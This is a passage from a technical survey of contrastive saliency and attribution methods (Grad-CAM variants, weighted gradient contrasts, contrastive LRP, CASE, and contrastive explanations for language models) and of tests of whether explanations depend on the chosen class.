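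The main numerical comparison with LIME measured only consistency, which doesn't show that an explanation leads to the chosen class. Widening the noise until every class appears also brings back the problem from the loan example, where the fit to the whole range hid the shortest route to approval. Repeating the few copies that reached a rare class gives them more influence but adds no new information about the class. If those copies landed in an unusual part of the class, the explanation will describe that part.

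CLIMAX may also leave out the most distant classes. For an image of a handwritten 2, Nanavati and Prasad found that the mixture model drew its extra samples from six groups of similar-looking digits and none from dissimilar ones such as 7. They regard this as an advantage because the samples stay relevant to the image. But if a user asks why the classifier didn't predict "7", the samples may again contain little or nothing about that class.

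## Comparing the chosen class with its rivals

CLIMAX and similar methods bring an explanation closer to a class by changing which altered copies of the input they sample. Gradient methods sample no copies, so researchers have instead replaced the chosen class's logit with a score that compares that class with its rivals.

### Selecting a class

To compute a class gradient, a program puts a starting number on each logit and works backward through the network to the input. If the starting numbers are $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the result is

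$$\sum_k s_k \nabla z_k .$$

Starting the backward pass with a 1 for "cat" and a 0 for every other class gives the gradient of the "cat" logit. Starting it with nonzero numbers for several classes gives a weighted sum of their gradients, still in a single pass.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman turned this result into a map by giving each pixel the largest absolute slope among its color channels. They reasoned that the pixels with the steepest slopes need the smallest change to affect the score most, and that these pixels probably lie on the object. In the 2013 ImageNet competition, they used the maps to draw a box around the object for each of the five highest-scoring classes. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network without information about where the objects were.

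Taking the absolute value of each slope loses its sign. This matters little for finding an object, but it matters more when explaining the "cat" score for a photograph of a dog, because a bright pixel in the map could count for or against the class. Other methods keep the sign and multiply each slope by the input value at that point, which estimates how much the score would fall if that value were set to zero.

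### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined the gradient with the network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid (14 by 14 in VGG-16) showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $N$ for the number of positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class's logit over each feature map:

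$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight $w_k^c$ estimates how much the class's logit depends on pattern $k$. The heatmap adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$E_c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discarded the negative values because they probably mark regions that belong to other classes, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. In one example, a network answered questions about a photograph of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap.

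The discarded regions can show what counts against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues recover them by reversing the sign of the gradient, so the map keeps exactly the values that were negative before. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, although the method doesn't produce an altered image. They say removing the contents of the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this variant Counterfactual-CAM.

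*Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) objects that reversing the gradient may fail to highlight the regions that support the negative explanation. This could happen in the earlier occlusion example, where covering the dog's head lowered the "cat" logit slightly and the "dog" logit a lot. A reversed map for "cat" would probably leave out the head because the head slightly raises the "cat" logit, even though it is the main reason the network didn't predict "cat".

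Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on classes with extremely low probabilities. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" to about $7 \times 10^{-17}$, but the Grad-CAM maps for these classes still located the dog and the cat.

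In "Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization", the map for "tiger cat" still highlights the cat when adversarial noise makes the network predict "airliner" with near certainty. The paper presents this as robustness to the noise, which is fair if the user wants to find the cat. However, the map can't explain why "tiger cat" scored lower than "airliner". The example is also a single image containing both a cat and a dog, so it doesn't show what Grad-CAM would highlight for "cat" in a photograph with only a dog.

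### Average, strongest-rival and weighted contrast

A contrastive gradient subtracts the gradients of the rivals from the gradient of the chosen class. The average contrast gives all the rivals equal weight:

$$\nabla z_c - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq c} \nabla z_k$$

The strongest-rival contrast subtracts only the gradient of $r$, the rival with the highest logit:

$$\nabla z_c - \nabla z_r$$

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed a weighted contrast, in which a rival's weight depends on how well it scores:

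$$\nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ are a softmax over the rivals alone, so they add up to 1.

The table below gives the starting numbers for a "cat" map when the logits are 8 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The last column shows the result for the pixel from the earlier example, which raises the "dog" logit at a rate of 3 and the "cat" logit at a rate of 1, and doesn't affect the "car" logit.

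| Map for "cat" | "dog" | "cat" | "car" | Value for the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average contrast | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Strongest-rival contrast | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Weighted contrast | −0.9997 | 1 | −0.0003 | −2.0 |

In each of the contrasts, the weights on the logits add up to zero. Adding the same function $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ times that sum to the gradient, so any shift common to all logits cancels. The plain gradient keeps the shift because its weights add up to 1.

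The average contrast has little effect when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, "dog" gets a weight of about 0.001. If the pixel affects no other logit, its value is 0.997, almost the same as without contrast. Wang and Wang saw this with a network that distinguishes 200 bird species, where the average-contrast maps looked almost identical to those from plain Grad-CAM.

The strongest-rival contrast compares only two classes. For the two highest-scoring classes, it gives the same map with opposite signs, since each is the other's strongest rival. The classifier gave one of Wang and Wang's photographs 48% for "groove-billed ani", 25% for "fish crow" and 18% for "shiny cowbird". The bird's head supported both "ani" and "cowbird", but "cowbird" more strongly. The weighted maps showed this difference, but the strongest-rival maps did not.

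Wang and Wang also give a simpler argument for some kind of contrast. A network can decide between two classes with a single output, whose sign gives the answer, or with two logits. They prove that the difference between the weights of the two logits plays the same role in training as the weights of the single output. An explanation of the two-logit network should therefore use the difference, as all three contrasts do when there are only two classes.

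### The weighted contrast and the probability gradient

The weighted contrast is also the gradient of the class probability, apart from a scale factor. The earlier formula for the log-probability gradient was $1 - p_c$ times a bracket in which each rival had the weight $p_k / (1 - p_c)$. That weight is the rival's share of the probability of all the rivals, which is $\alpha_k$, so the bracket is the weighted contrast. Since the log-probability gradient also equals $\nabla p_c / p_c$,

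$$\nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla z_k = \frac{\nabla p_c}{p_c (1 - p_c)} .$$

The right-hand side is also the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$. So for small changes to the input, the weighted contrast measures the same change in log-odds that Zintgraf and colleagues measured by replacing patches.

Backpropagating from the class's probability instead of its logit gives a weighted contrast. Applying the weights directly to the logits is safer when the class is so unlikely that the gradient of its probability would vanish.

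The same equality holds for any map that depends linearly on the gradient, including Grad-CAM without its last step. That step breaks the equality by removing negative values, which the contrast needs. Other methods need more changes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge adapted the FullGrad method in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, but the maps were entirely negative until they normalized them. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, most Grad-CAM explanations seemed unrelated to the picture, with or without contrast. A method that traces the network's attention back to the patches did better. For a dish to which the network gave high probabilities of both pad thai and rice, this method highlighted the noodles for the first class and the rice for the second.

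### When one rival has nearly all the weight

In the dog photograph, the weighted contrast for "cat" is almost exactly the "cat" gradient minus the "dog" gradient, so it barely differs from the strongest-rival contrast. The advantage Wang and Wang found for their method comes from photographs in which several classes compete.

The "dog" gradient may also be much larger than the "cat" gradient. Eriksson and colleagues compared gradient sizes for 145 classes on 1,000 random ImageNet images and found that classes with higher logits tended to have larger gradients. They expect the explanation for a dominant class to be about three to four times as large as those for other classes.

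Suppose the "dog" gradient is four times as long as the "cat" gradient and at right angles to it. The contrast map for "cat" then has a cosine similarity of $4/\sqrt{17}$, or 0.97, with the sign-reversed "dog" map, where 1 means the two maps have the same pattern and 0 means they are unrelated. The contrast map would mostly show evidence for the dog, colored as evidence against the cat.

Explaining "teapot" instead of "cat" would hardly change the contrast map. If the "teapot" gradient is as long as the "cat" gradient and at right angles to the other two gradients, the maps for "cat" and "teapot" have a similarity of $16/17$, or 0.94.

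Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues encountered this problem in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*. They explain why a network predicted class $P$ and not class $Q$ by computing the training loss as if $Q$ were the correct label, then using its gradient in Grad-CAM in place of the logit gradient. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_Q$, the starting number for each class $k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for $Q$ and 0 for the others. If $Q$ is "cat", the starting numbers for "dog", "cat" and "car" are about 0.997, −0.998 and 0.0003. This is the weighted contrast multiplied by $-(1 - p_c)$, so the map highlights what favors "dog" over "cat".

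The method gave sensible results for similar classes. It highlighted the neck to explain why a bird was a spoonbill and not a flamingo, and the snout to explain why a dog was a bull mastiff and not a boxer. Prabhushankar and colleagues also computed the maps for all 999 alternatives to "bull mastiff" and report that most of them were the same. The map highlighted the dog's face whether the alternative was a golf ball or a minibus. They show only pictures and don't measure how similar the maps were, but the formula does predict that most would be the same.

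Such a map is defensible but reveals little about "cat" in particular, such as whether the ears looked almost like a cat's. The network predicted "dog" because the photograph looks like a dog, which is a good reason for not predicting another class, such as "golf ball". The map also correctly shows that slightly weakening the highlighted features would raise the odds of "cat". But this would raise the odds of "wolf" too, and the network might well predict "wolf" before "cat".

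Eriksson and colleagues suggest normalizing the maps before subtracting them. In the example, giving all three gradients the same length would lower the similarity between the "cat" and "teapot" maps from 0.94 to 0.5. However, the result would no longer be the gradient of the probability, and a shift common to all logits would no longer cancel.

A user could also leave the predicted class out of the comparison. Wang and Wang note that their method works with any subset of classes. Comparing "cat" only with "fox" and "rabbit" would show which parts of the dog photograph favor "cat" over two other classes the network did not predict. Common shifts still cancel, but the result no longer explains why the network predicted "dog".

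### Testing contrast on birds

Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on five collections of similar-looking things, including birds, cars and food. For each photograph, they made a Grad-CAM map for the class with the second-highest probability, kept the regions where the map was positive and blurred the rest. If the map is good, blurring should make the second class more probable relative to the first. They measured the class's relative probability, which for the second class is

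$$\frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits of the two highest-scoring classes in the original photograph.

The model gave one bird image a 73% probability of being a "northern fulmar" and a 22% probability of being a "black-footed albatross". Blurring the negative regions of the plain "albatross" map lowered the probability of "albatross" to 1.3%, while blurring the negative regions of the weighted map raised it to 83.5%.

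Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment on the CUB-200 bird collection with their own code. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map so that neither gained an advantage by marking a larger area. The table shows the average relative probability of the chosen class.

| Chosen class | Whole photograph | Positive regions, plain map | Positive regions, weighted map | Negative regions, plain map | Negative regions, weighted map |
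|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second-highest | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping the positive regions for the second class raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.461 with the plain map and to 0.759 with the weighted map. Wang and Wang's own figures were similar, at 0.290, 0.406 and 0.776. Surprisingly, keeping only the plain map's negative regions also made the second class more likely. The weighted map correctly separated regions that favored the class from those that didn't.

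This is good evidence about photographs with two plausible classes. Both experiments used only photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, so they did not test classes far from the input.

Eriksson and colleagues tested photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, but they report results only for the highest-scoring class. Its relative probability started at 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the plain map and 0.979 with the weighted one, and keeping the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351. They explain that the gradients of many weak rivals largely cancel one another, so the weighted map becomes similar to the plain map. That reasoning doesn't apply when explaining a class far behind the highest-scoring one, because nearly all the weight then falls on the highest-scoring class and nothing cancels its gradient.

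While reproducing the work, Eriksson and colleagues also found errors. In another experiment, Wang and Wang shifted every pixel of 50,000 ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction indicated by the map. They wrote that no pixel could move by more than 0.001, but they told Eriksson and colleagues that the real limit had been 0.003. The printed formula didn't enforce any useful limit, since it let a pixel take any value from 0 to 1, and it used the map of the original image at every step instead of recomputing it. The paper also didn't explain how the heatmaps were drawn, and the reproduced ones had much larger negative areas. After correcting the formula, Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main result that the weighted and strongest-rival gradients raised the probability of the class and the network's accuracy, while the plain and average-contrast gradients raised the logit.

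Their more serious objection is that these experiments measure success by the class probability, so a method that follows the gradient of the probability should beat one that follows the gradient of the logit. This is almost a mathematical necessity in the pixel-shifting experiment, because when every pixel may move by the same tiny amount, following the sign of the probability gradient raises the probability fastest. The blurring experiment is less circular, because blurring half a photograph is a large change and Grad-CAM is only a rough summary of the gradient. The gap between 0.461 and 0.759 is informative, but it doesn't show that people understand the classifier better from the weighted map.

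### Contrastive relevance propagation

Some methods work backward through a network with rules of their own in place of gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit of a class and divides it among the neurons one layer down, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. A common rule gives neuron $i$ the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j ,$$

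where $x_i$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer, or zero if that weight is negative. Each neuron $j$ hands down its whole relevance in proportion to what it received, so the pixel values add up to the original logit.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP maps hardly depend on the class being explained. In three well-known networks, an image's maps were almost identical across its three highest-scoring classes, and across ten classes chosen at random from its top 100. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' ReLU and pooling units. The input determines which of these units are active, and only active units can pass relevance down, so much the same pixels receive it whatever the class.

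Their contrastive version makes a second map for an artificial opposite of the class, such as "not zebra" for "zebra", then subtracts it from the first and keeps only the positive values. Both maps distribute the same total, so they can be compared without rescaling. One way to build the opposite is to share the score equally among all the other classes. Another is to reverse the signs of the last-layer weights that lead to the chosen class.

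In photographs of zebras and elephants together, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for both classes, while the contrastive maps highlighted only the animal that matched the class. Gu and colleagues also covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the peak of each map for the correct class and measured how far the class's score fell.

| Map | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
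| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The improvement on VGG16 was small. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did better, even though its maps are known to look nearly the same for every class. A method can evidently score well in this experiment by finding any important patch, so the zebra and elephant examples are better evidence that the contrastive maps depend on the class.

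Neither version of the opposite gives much weight to the class that won. With 1,000 classes, the equal shares give "dog" only 1/999 of the comparison, as in the average contrast, and the version with reversed weights uses no other class at all. A map for "cat" is therefore less likely to turn into a reversed map of the dog, but it also can't show why "dog" beat "cat". The two versions located objects about equally well with VGG16, so the benefit may come mostly from removing the pattern common to all LRP maps, and less from information about the rivals.

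Far classes raise a further problem because their logits can be negative. A negative score changes the sign of the difference between the two maps, so the method would keep the pixels that matter more to the opposite of the class. Gu and colleagues drew their random classes from the top 100 to keep the score positive. They also acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps.

### Why one word and not another

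A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each token is a class. Yin and Neubig argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) that explaining one token on its own mixes together too many decisions, such as its part of speech, tense and meaning.

For the text "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". A plain gradient explanation gave the most weight to "from", which explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing" but not why that verb is "barking". When Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the explanation highlighted "dog". When they asked why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", the explanation highlighted "stop".

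They take the difference between the model's outputs for the two tokens. If $q_t$ is the output for the predicted token, $q_f$ the output for the rival and $x_i$ the list of numbers that represents the $i$-th input token, the contrastive score is

$$S(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} (q_t - q_f) \cdot x_i .$$

They also tried two other methods. One uses only the size of the gradient, which gives the same scores if the two tokens swap places. The other erases each input token in turn.

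This is the strongest-rival contrast, except that the user picks the rival. If the rival is an unlikely token, it matters whether the difference is taken between logits, log-probabilities or probabilities. Logits and log-probabilities give the same result because the softmax denominator cancels, and both tokens contribute fully to the difference. With probabilities, the rival's gradient shrinks along with its probability, and the difference becomes a plain explanation of the predicted token.

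Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in whether they are grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the word that makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. They selected 12 types of pair and wrote rules to identify the deciding word. For both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, the contrastive explanations generally ranked this word higher than the plain ones did. The plain explanations did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the contrastive explanations had a larger advantage when the deciding word was farther from the predicted one, perhaps because plain explanations tend to favor the token just before the prediction.

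Yin and Neubig also asked people to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred, and report that contrastive explanations significantly improved the guesses. Half of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, and the other half were pairs the model often confuses. As in the bird experiments, the rivals were close. For an implausible rival such as "Tuesday", the explanation would probably point to "from" again, since almost any "-ing" verb fits better than a day of the week.

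A suitable rival can be hard to find, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) shows. Tan, Zhang and colleagues studied real mistakes by small language models on four benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong and a better token to compare it with. They then used a version of LRP for language models to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens. They accepted a pair only if putting in the better token led to a correct answer and the model had preferred the wrong token by more than 1 logit, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the better one.

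| Benchmark | Mistakes collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Acting as an agent (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

Overall, about one mistake in five had a usable pair. Tan and colleagues deliberately kept the conditions strict and also experimented with other rivals, so a looser standard would cover more cases. But a correct answer may differ from a wrong one in many tokens. No single class then represents the correct answer, so there is no one logit to subtract. The low shares are consistent with this difficulty. Even for the selected mistakes, Tan and colleagues conclude that the explanations were informative in some cases but not in general.

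Requiring the better token to lead to a correct answer is still useful, because it checks the rival by running the model, whereas the other contrastive methods assume the rival is relevant. The requirement doesn't check the explanation, though, because replacing an output token doesn't show which input tokens would have made the model produce the replacement.

Many explanations of language models still don't compare the chosen output with a rival. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes methods that explain the logit of a single answer, either by replacing each input token with a padding token or by adding up gradients along a path from an all-padding input to the actual input. *DeltaTrace* (2026) compares the original prompt with a version in which some tokens are masked. It measures how the masking changes the model's score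 for a fixed response and divides the whole change among the tokens. Because the response is fixed, the result shows which parts of the prompt made that response more or less likely, but not why the model scored it above another.

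## Testing whether an explanation depends on the chosen class

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would have no reason to doubt it, so Rudin objects to papers that demonstrate a method only on the correct class. If the maps are the same for every class, the map for the correct class can look convincing even when the classifier is always wrong.

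Class sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the chosen class changes and the input stays the same. A common test, Random Logit, measures how similar the map for the true or predicted class is to the map for a random class. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measures this similarity with SSIM, which scores how closely the patterns in two images match and equals 1 when the images are identical.

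Another test changes the network's weights. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) describes both tests for a network that predicts the decade from a temperature map. Random Logit keeps the network the same and explains a different decade, while the weight test adds noise to the weights and explains the new prediction. The tests have similar effects at the last layer, where the logit of class $c$ is $w_c^\top h$ plus a constant, and $h$ is the output of the layer below. Choosing another class replaces $w_c$ with that class's weights, and randomizing the last layer replaces it with random numbers, so a method that ignores $w_c$ fails both tests.

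Class sensitivity is also different from faithfulness. A method that drew a different random pattern for each class would be very class-sensitive but would explain nothing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) accordingly treats Random Logit as a sanity check, not a measure of faithfulness.

Two similar maps can both be correct. In a classifier with two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so taking absolute values makes the maps identical. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* gives another case, where something else in the picture influences both classes and dominates both maps. The "husky" and "flute" maps could both describe their logits correctly, but they wouldn't show why the network preferred one class.

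### Why some maps ignore the class

Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet produce much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. Both set negative signals to zero on the way back through the network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this can make a map reproduce the input image whatever the class.

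Their simplest case is a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Its logit for class $c$ is

$$z_c = \sum_i \sum_j V_{ij,c}\, \max(0,\; w_i^\top y_j),$$

where $y_j$ is a patch of the image, $w_i$ is a filter and $V_{ij,c}$ is the weight that connects them to the class. At patch $j$, the plain gradient adds up the filters that are active there, each multiplied by its $V_{ij,c}$. Filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average. But the random weights $V_{ij,c}$ are positive about as often as negative, so the resemblance cancels out and leaves noise.

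Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights $V_{ij,c}$, so the resemblance no longer cancels, and with enough filters the sum becomes a copy of the patch. The class has little effect on the result because the positive weights have the same average for every class.

The argument for trained networks is less rigorous. Nie and colleagues compared two randomly picked neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that their incoming weights had very similar distributions. They infer that the modified gradients from all the neurons in that layer are nearly the same, so combining them differently for each class hardly changes the map. Training does change which parts of the image appear in the map, because the filters drop patches without edges, but this filtering doesn't depend on the class either.

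They then made maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The plain gradient maps differed far more between classes than the maps from the other two methods. This was true for both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. A large difference between maps therefore doesn't show that either contains useful information.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found another cause in methods that pass back only positive relevance, including the common LRP rule. At each layer, such a rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose there are two neurons per layer, and each passes two-thirds of its relevance to one neuron below and one-third to the other:

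$$A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Relevance starts at $(1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 1)$ for the other. After one layer, these become $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. After five layers, they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the explanation is almost the same for both classes.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches the form $c\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$. The class then affects only the scale of the map, which normalization removes.

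On 200 images, the methods with this problem had an SSIM very close to 1 between the map for the true class and the map for a random class. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The weight test divided the methods into the same two groups. Of the methods that modify backpropagation, only DeepLIFT passed, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

Sixt and colleagues disagree with Gu and colleagues, who blamed ReLU and pooling units for LRP's lack of class sensitivity. The plain gradient supports Sixt and colleagues, since it passes through the same units and still varies with the class. They also say that contrastive LRP doesn't solve the problem. It subtracts one map from another that is almost identical, so it displays the small difference between them.

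### Different comparisons, different answers

Nielsen and colleagues compared seven gradient-based methods by making maps of the same image for several classes. They measured the Spearman correlation between each map and the map for the true class, which is high when the pixels rank in a similar order in both maps. Most methods produced similar maps whatever the class, and Grad-CAM was the exception.

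Their conclusion seems to conflict with the large differences that Nie and colleagues measured for plain gradients. The choice of measure may explain part of this, because if both maps give the object higher values than the background, their rank correlation can be high even when individual pixels differ a lot. The tutorial's comparison is also an illustration rather than a large experiment.

Grad-CAM did much worse when *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the maps for the two most likely classes. The paper measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common, which would average 5% for random maps. Its standard was lenient, requiring only that the median overlap be below 50%.

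For each network and dataset, the study sampled 1,000 images and kept those that the network classified correctly. It used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and compares the ranks above and below that value. A small p-value means the overlap was reliably below 50%. Besides Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, the study tested three related methods that combine a network's feature maps in different ways. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet.

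| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

On ResNet and VGG, Grad-CAM's p-value is close to 1, so its two maps usually shared more than half of their top pixels. This doesn't contradict the tutorial or the earlier examples in which Grad-CAM separated a dog from a cat, because the two most likely classes are often similar, and the same part of an animal may support both. Williamson and colleagues say that maps for "terrier" and "poodle" should differ less than maps for "airplane" and "barbell", but their test doesn't account for how similar the classes are.

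The test is also less reliable for coarse or empty maps. ResNet-50's last feature maps have only 49 cells, so the top 5% covers the area of about two and a half cells, and the result depends mostly on where each map peaks. Score-CAM passed on ResNet, although Williamson and colleagues describe its maps in their ResNet examples as often identical or absent. An empty map might pass because its "top" pixels are arbitrary.

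### The choice of layer

Every method passed on DenseNet, and Williamson and colleagues first attributed this to the network itself. They retrained it on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, and every method still passed. But when they took the maps from the ImageNet network's final normalization layer instead of its last convolutional layer, only CASE and Score-CAM passed, and the p-values for the other four methods rose to 1.

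They suggest that the convolutional layer works better because it is selective. On average, fewer than 20 of its channels were active for a class, compared with several hundred in the layers they used from the other networks.

A simpler explanation for the low count is DenseNet's design. In the standard DenseNet-201, this convolutional layer produces only 32 channels. The network appends them to the channels from earlier layers, and the classifier uses all 1,920. A map from this layer therefore leaves out most of what the classifier uses. Maps for different classes may differ because they show a small and unusual part of the evidence, so it isn't clear that this layer gives better explanations.

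### Removing what the rivals share

CASE itself is a variant of Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient $\gamma_c$ of the chosen class's logit with respect to the feature maps, and the average gradient $\bar\gamma$ of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then removes the part of $\gamma_c$ that points along $\bar\gamma$:

$$\gamma_c^{\perp} = \gamma_c - \frac{\gamma_c^\top \bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

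The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. CASE then uses the result to weight the feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. Using one, five or ten rival classes instead of three made little difference.

This formula partly guarantees success in the overlap test. Suppose the two most likely classes are each other's only rivals, and their gradients have a cosine similarity of $s$. After the correction, the similarity is exactly $-s$, so a similarity of 0.9 becomes $-0.9$. The maps are then bound to look different, whether or not the difference helps anyone understand the network. With three rivals the effect is weaker, but CASE still does well on the test partly because it is designed to reduce overlap between classes.

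If $\gamma_c$ and $\bar\gamma$ are parallel, nothing remains after the correction. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps, and in every one at least a ten-thousandth of the gradient's length remained. This check rules out maps that have vanished completely, but a map made from 1% of the original gradient would pass.

CASE has an advantage over subtraction when the chosen class is far from the input. A "dog" gradient four times as long as the "cat" gradient can dominate a subtracted map, but CASE uses a projection, so the length of the "dog" gradient hardly matters. If the two gradients are at right angles, CASE leaves the "cat" gradient unchanged.

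However, the rivals are the classes that the network typically confuses with the explained class, whatever the photograph shows. For "cat", they might be "lynx", "fox" and "rabbit", even if the network predicted "dog". The map would then not explain why "dog" scored higher than "cat". The projection also does not cancel a function added to every logit, so two networks with the same probabilities can have different CASE maps.

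Williamson and colleagues tested fidelity by removing the top 5% of pixels from each image and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
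| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

In 15 of the 20 comparisons, CASE did not differ significantly from the other method. It did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt, and significantly worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG. According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but in the paper's table Grad-CAM++ has a smaller drop than CASE (0.102 against 0.132). If the table is correct, CASE did significantly better than Grad-CAM++ on VGG.

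Williamson and colleagues point out that the features that distinguish a class from competing classes needn't be the ones whose removal most lowers the class's probability. That is plausible, but it means this test can't show whether CASE found the distinguishing features. The test also covers only the predicted class, so it provides no evidence about maps for the second class or a less likely one.

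### Deletion and insertion for an unlikely class

Two widely used tests, deletion and insertion, track the class's score as they remove or add pixels. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important for the class, as ranked by the map, and a faster fall in the score means a better map. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a faster rise is better. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under the score curve.

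These tests work very differently for a class that already has almost no probability. In the earlier dog photograph, the probability of "dog" starts at 99.7% and can fall a long way, but "cat" starts at 0.25% and can fall by only a quarter of a percentage point, even with a perfect map.

The probability of "cat" can also rise when deletion removes evidence for "cat". For example, the dog's pointed ears might add 2 to the "cat" logit and nothing to the "dog" logit, while its fur adds 2 to "cat" and 3 to "dog".

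| Image | Logits for "dog", "cat", "car" | Probability of "cat" | Log-odds of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 8, 2, 0 | 0.25% | −6.0 |
| Ears removed | 8, 0, 0 | 0.03% | −8.0 |
| Fur removed | 5, 0, 0 | 0.66% | −5.0 |
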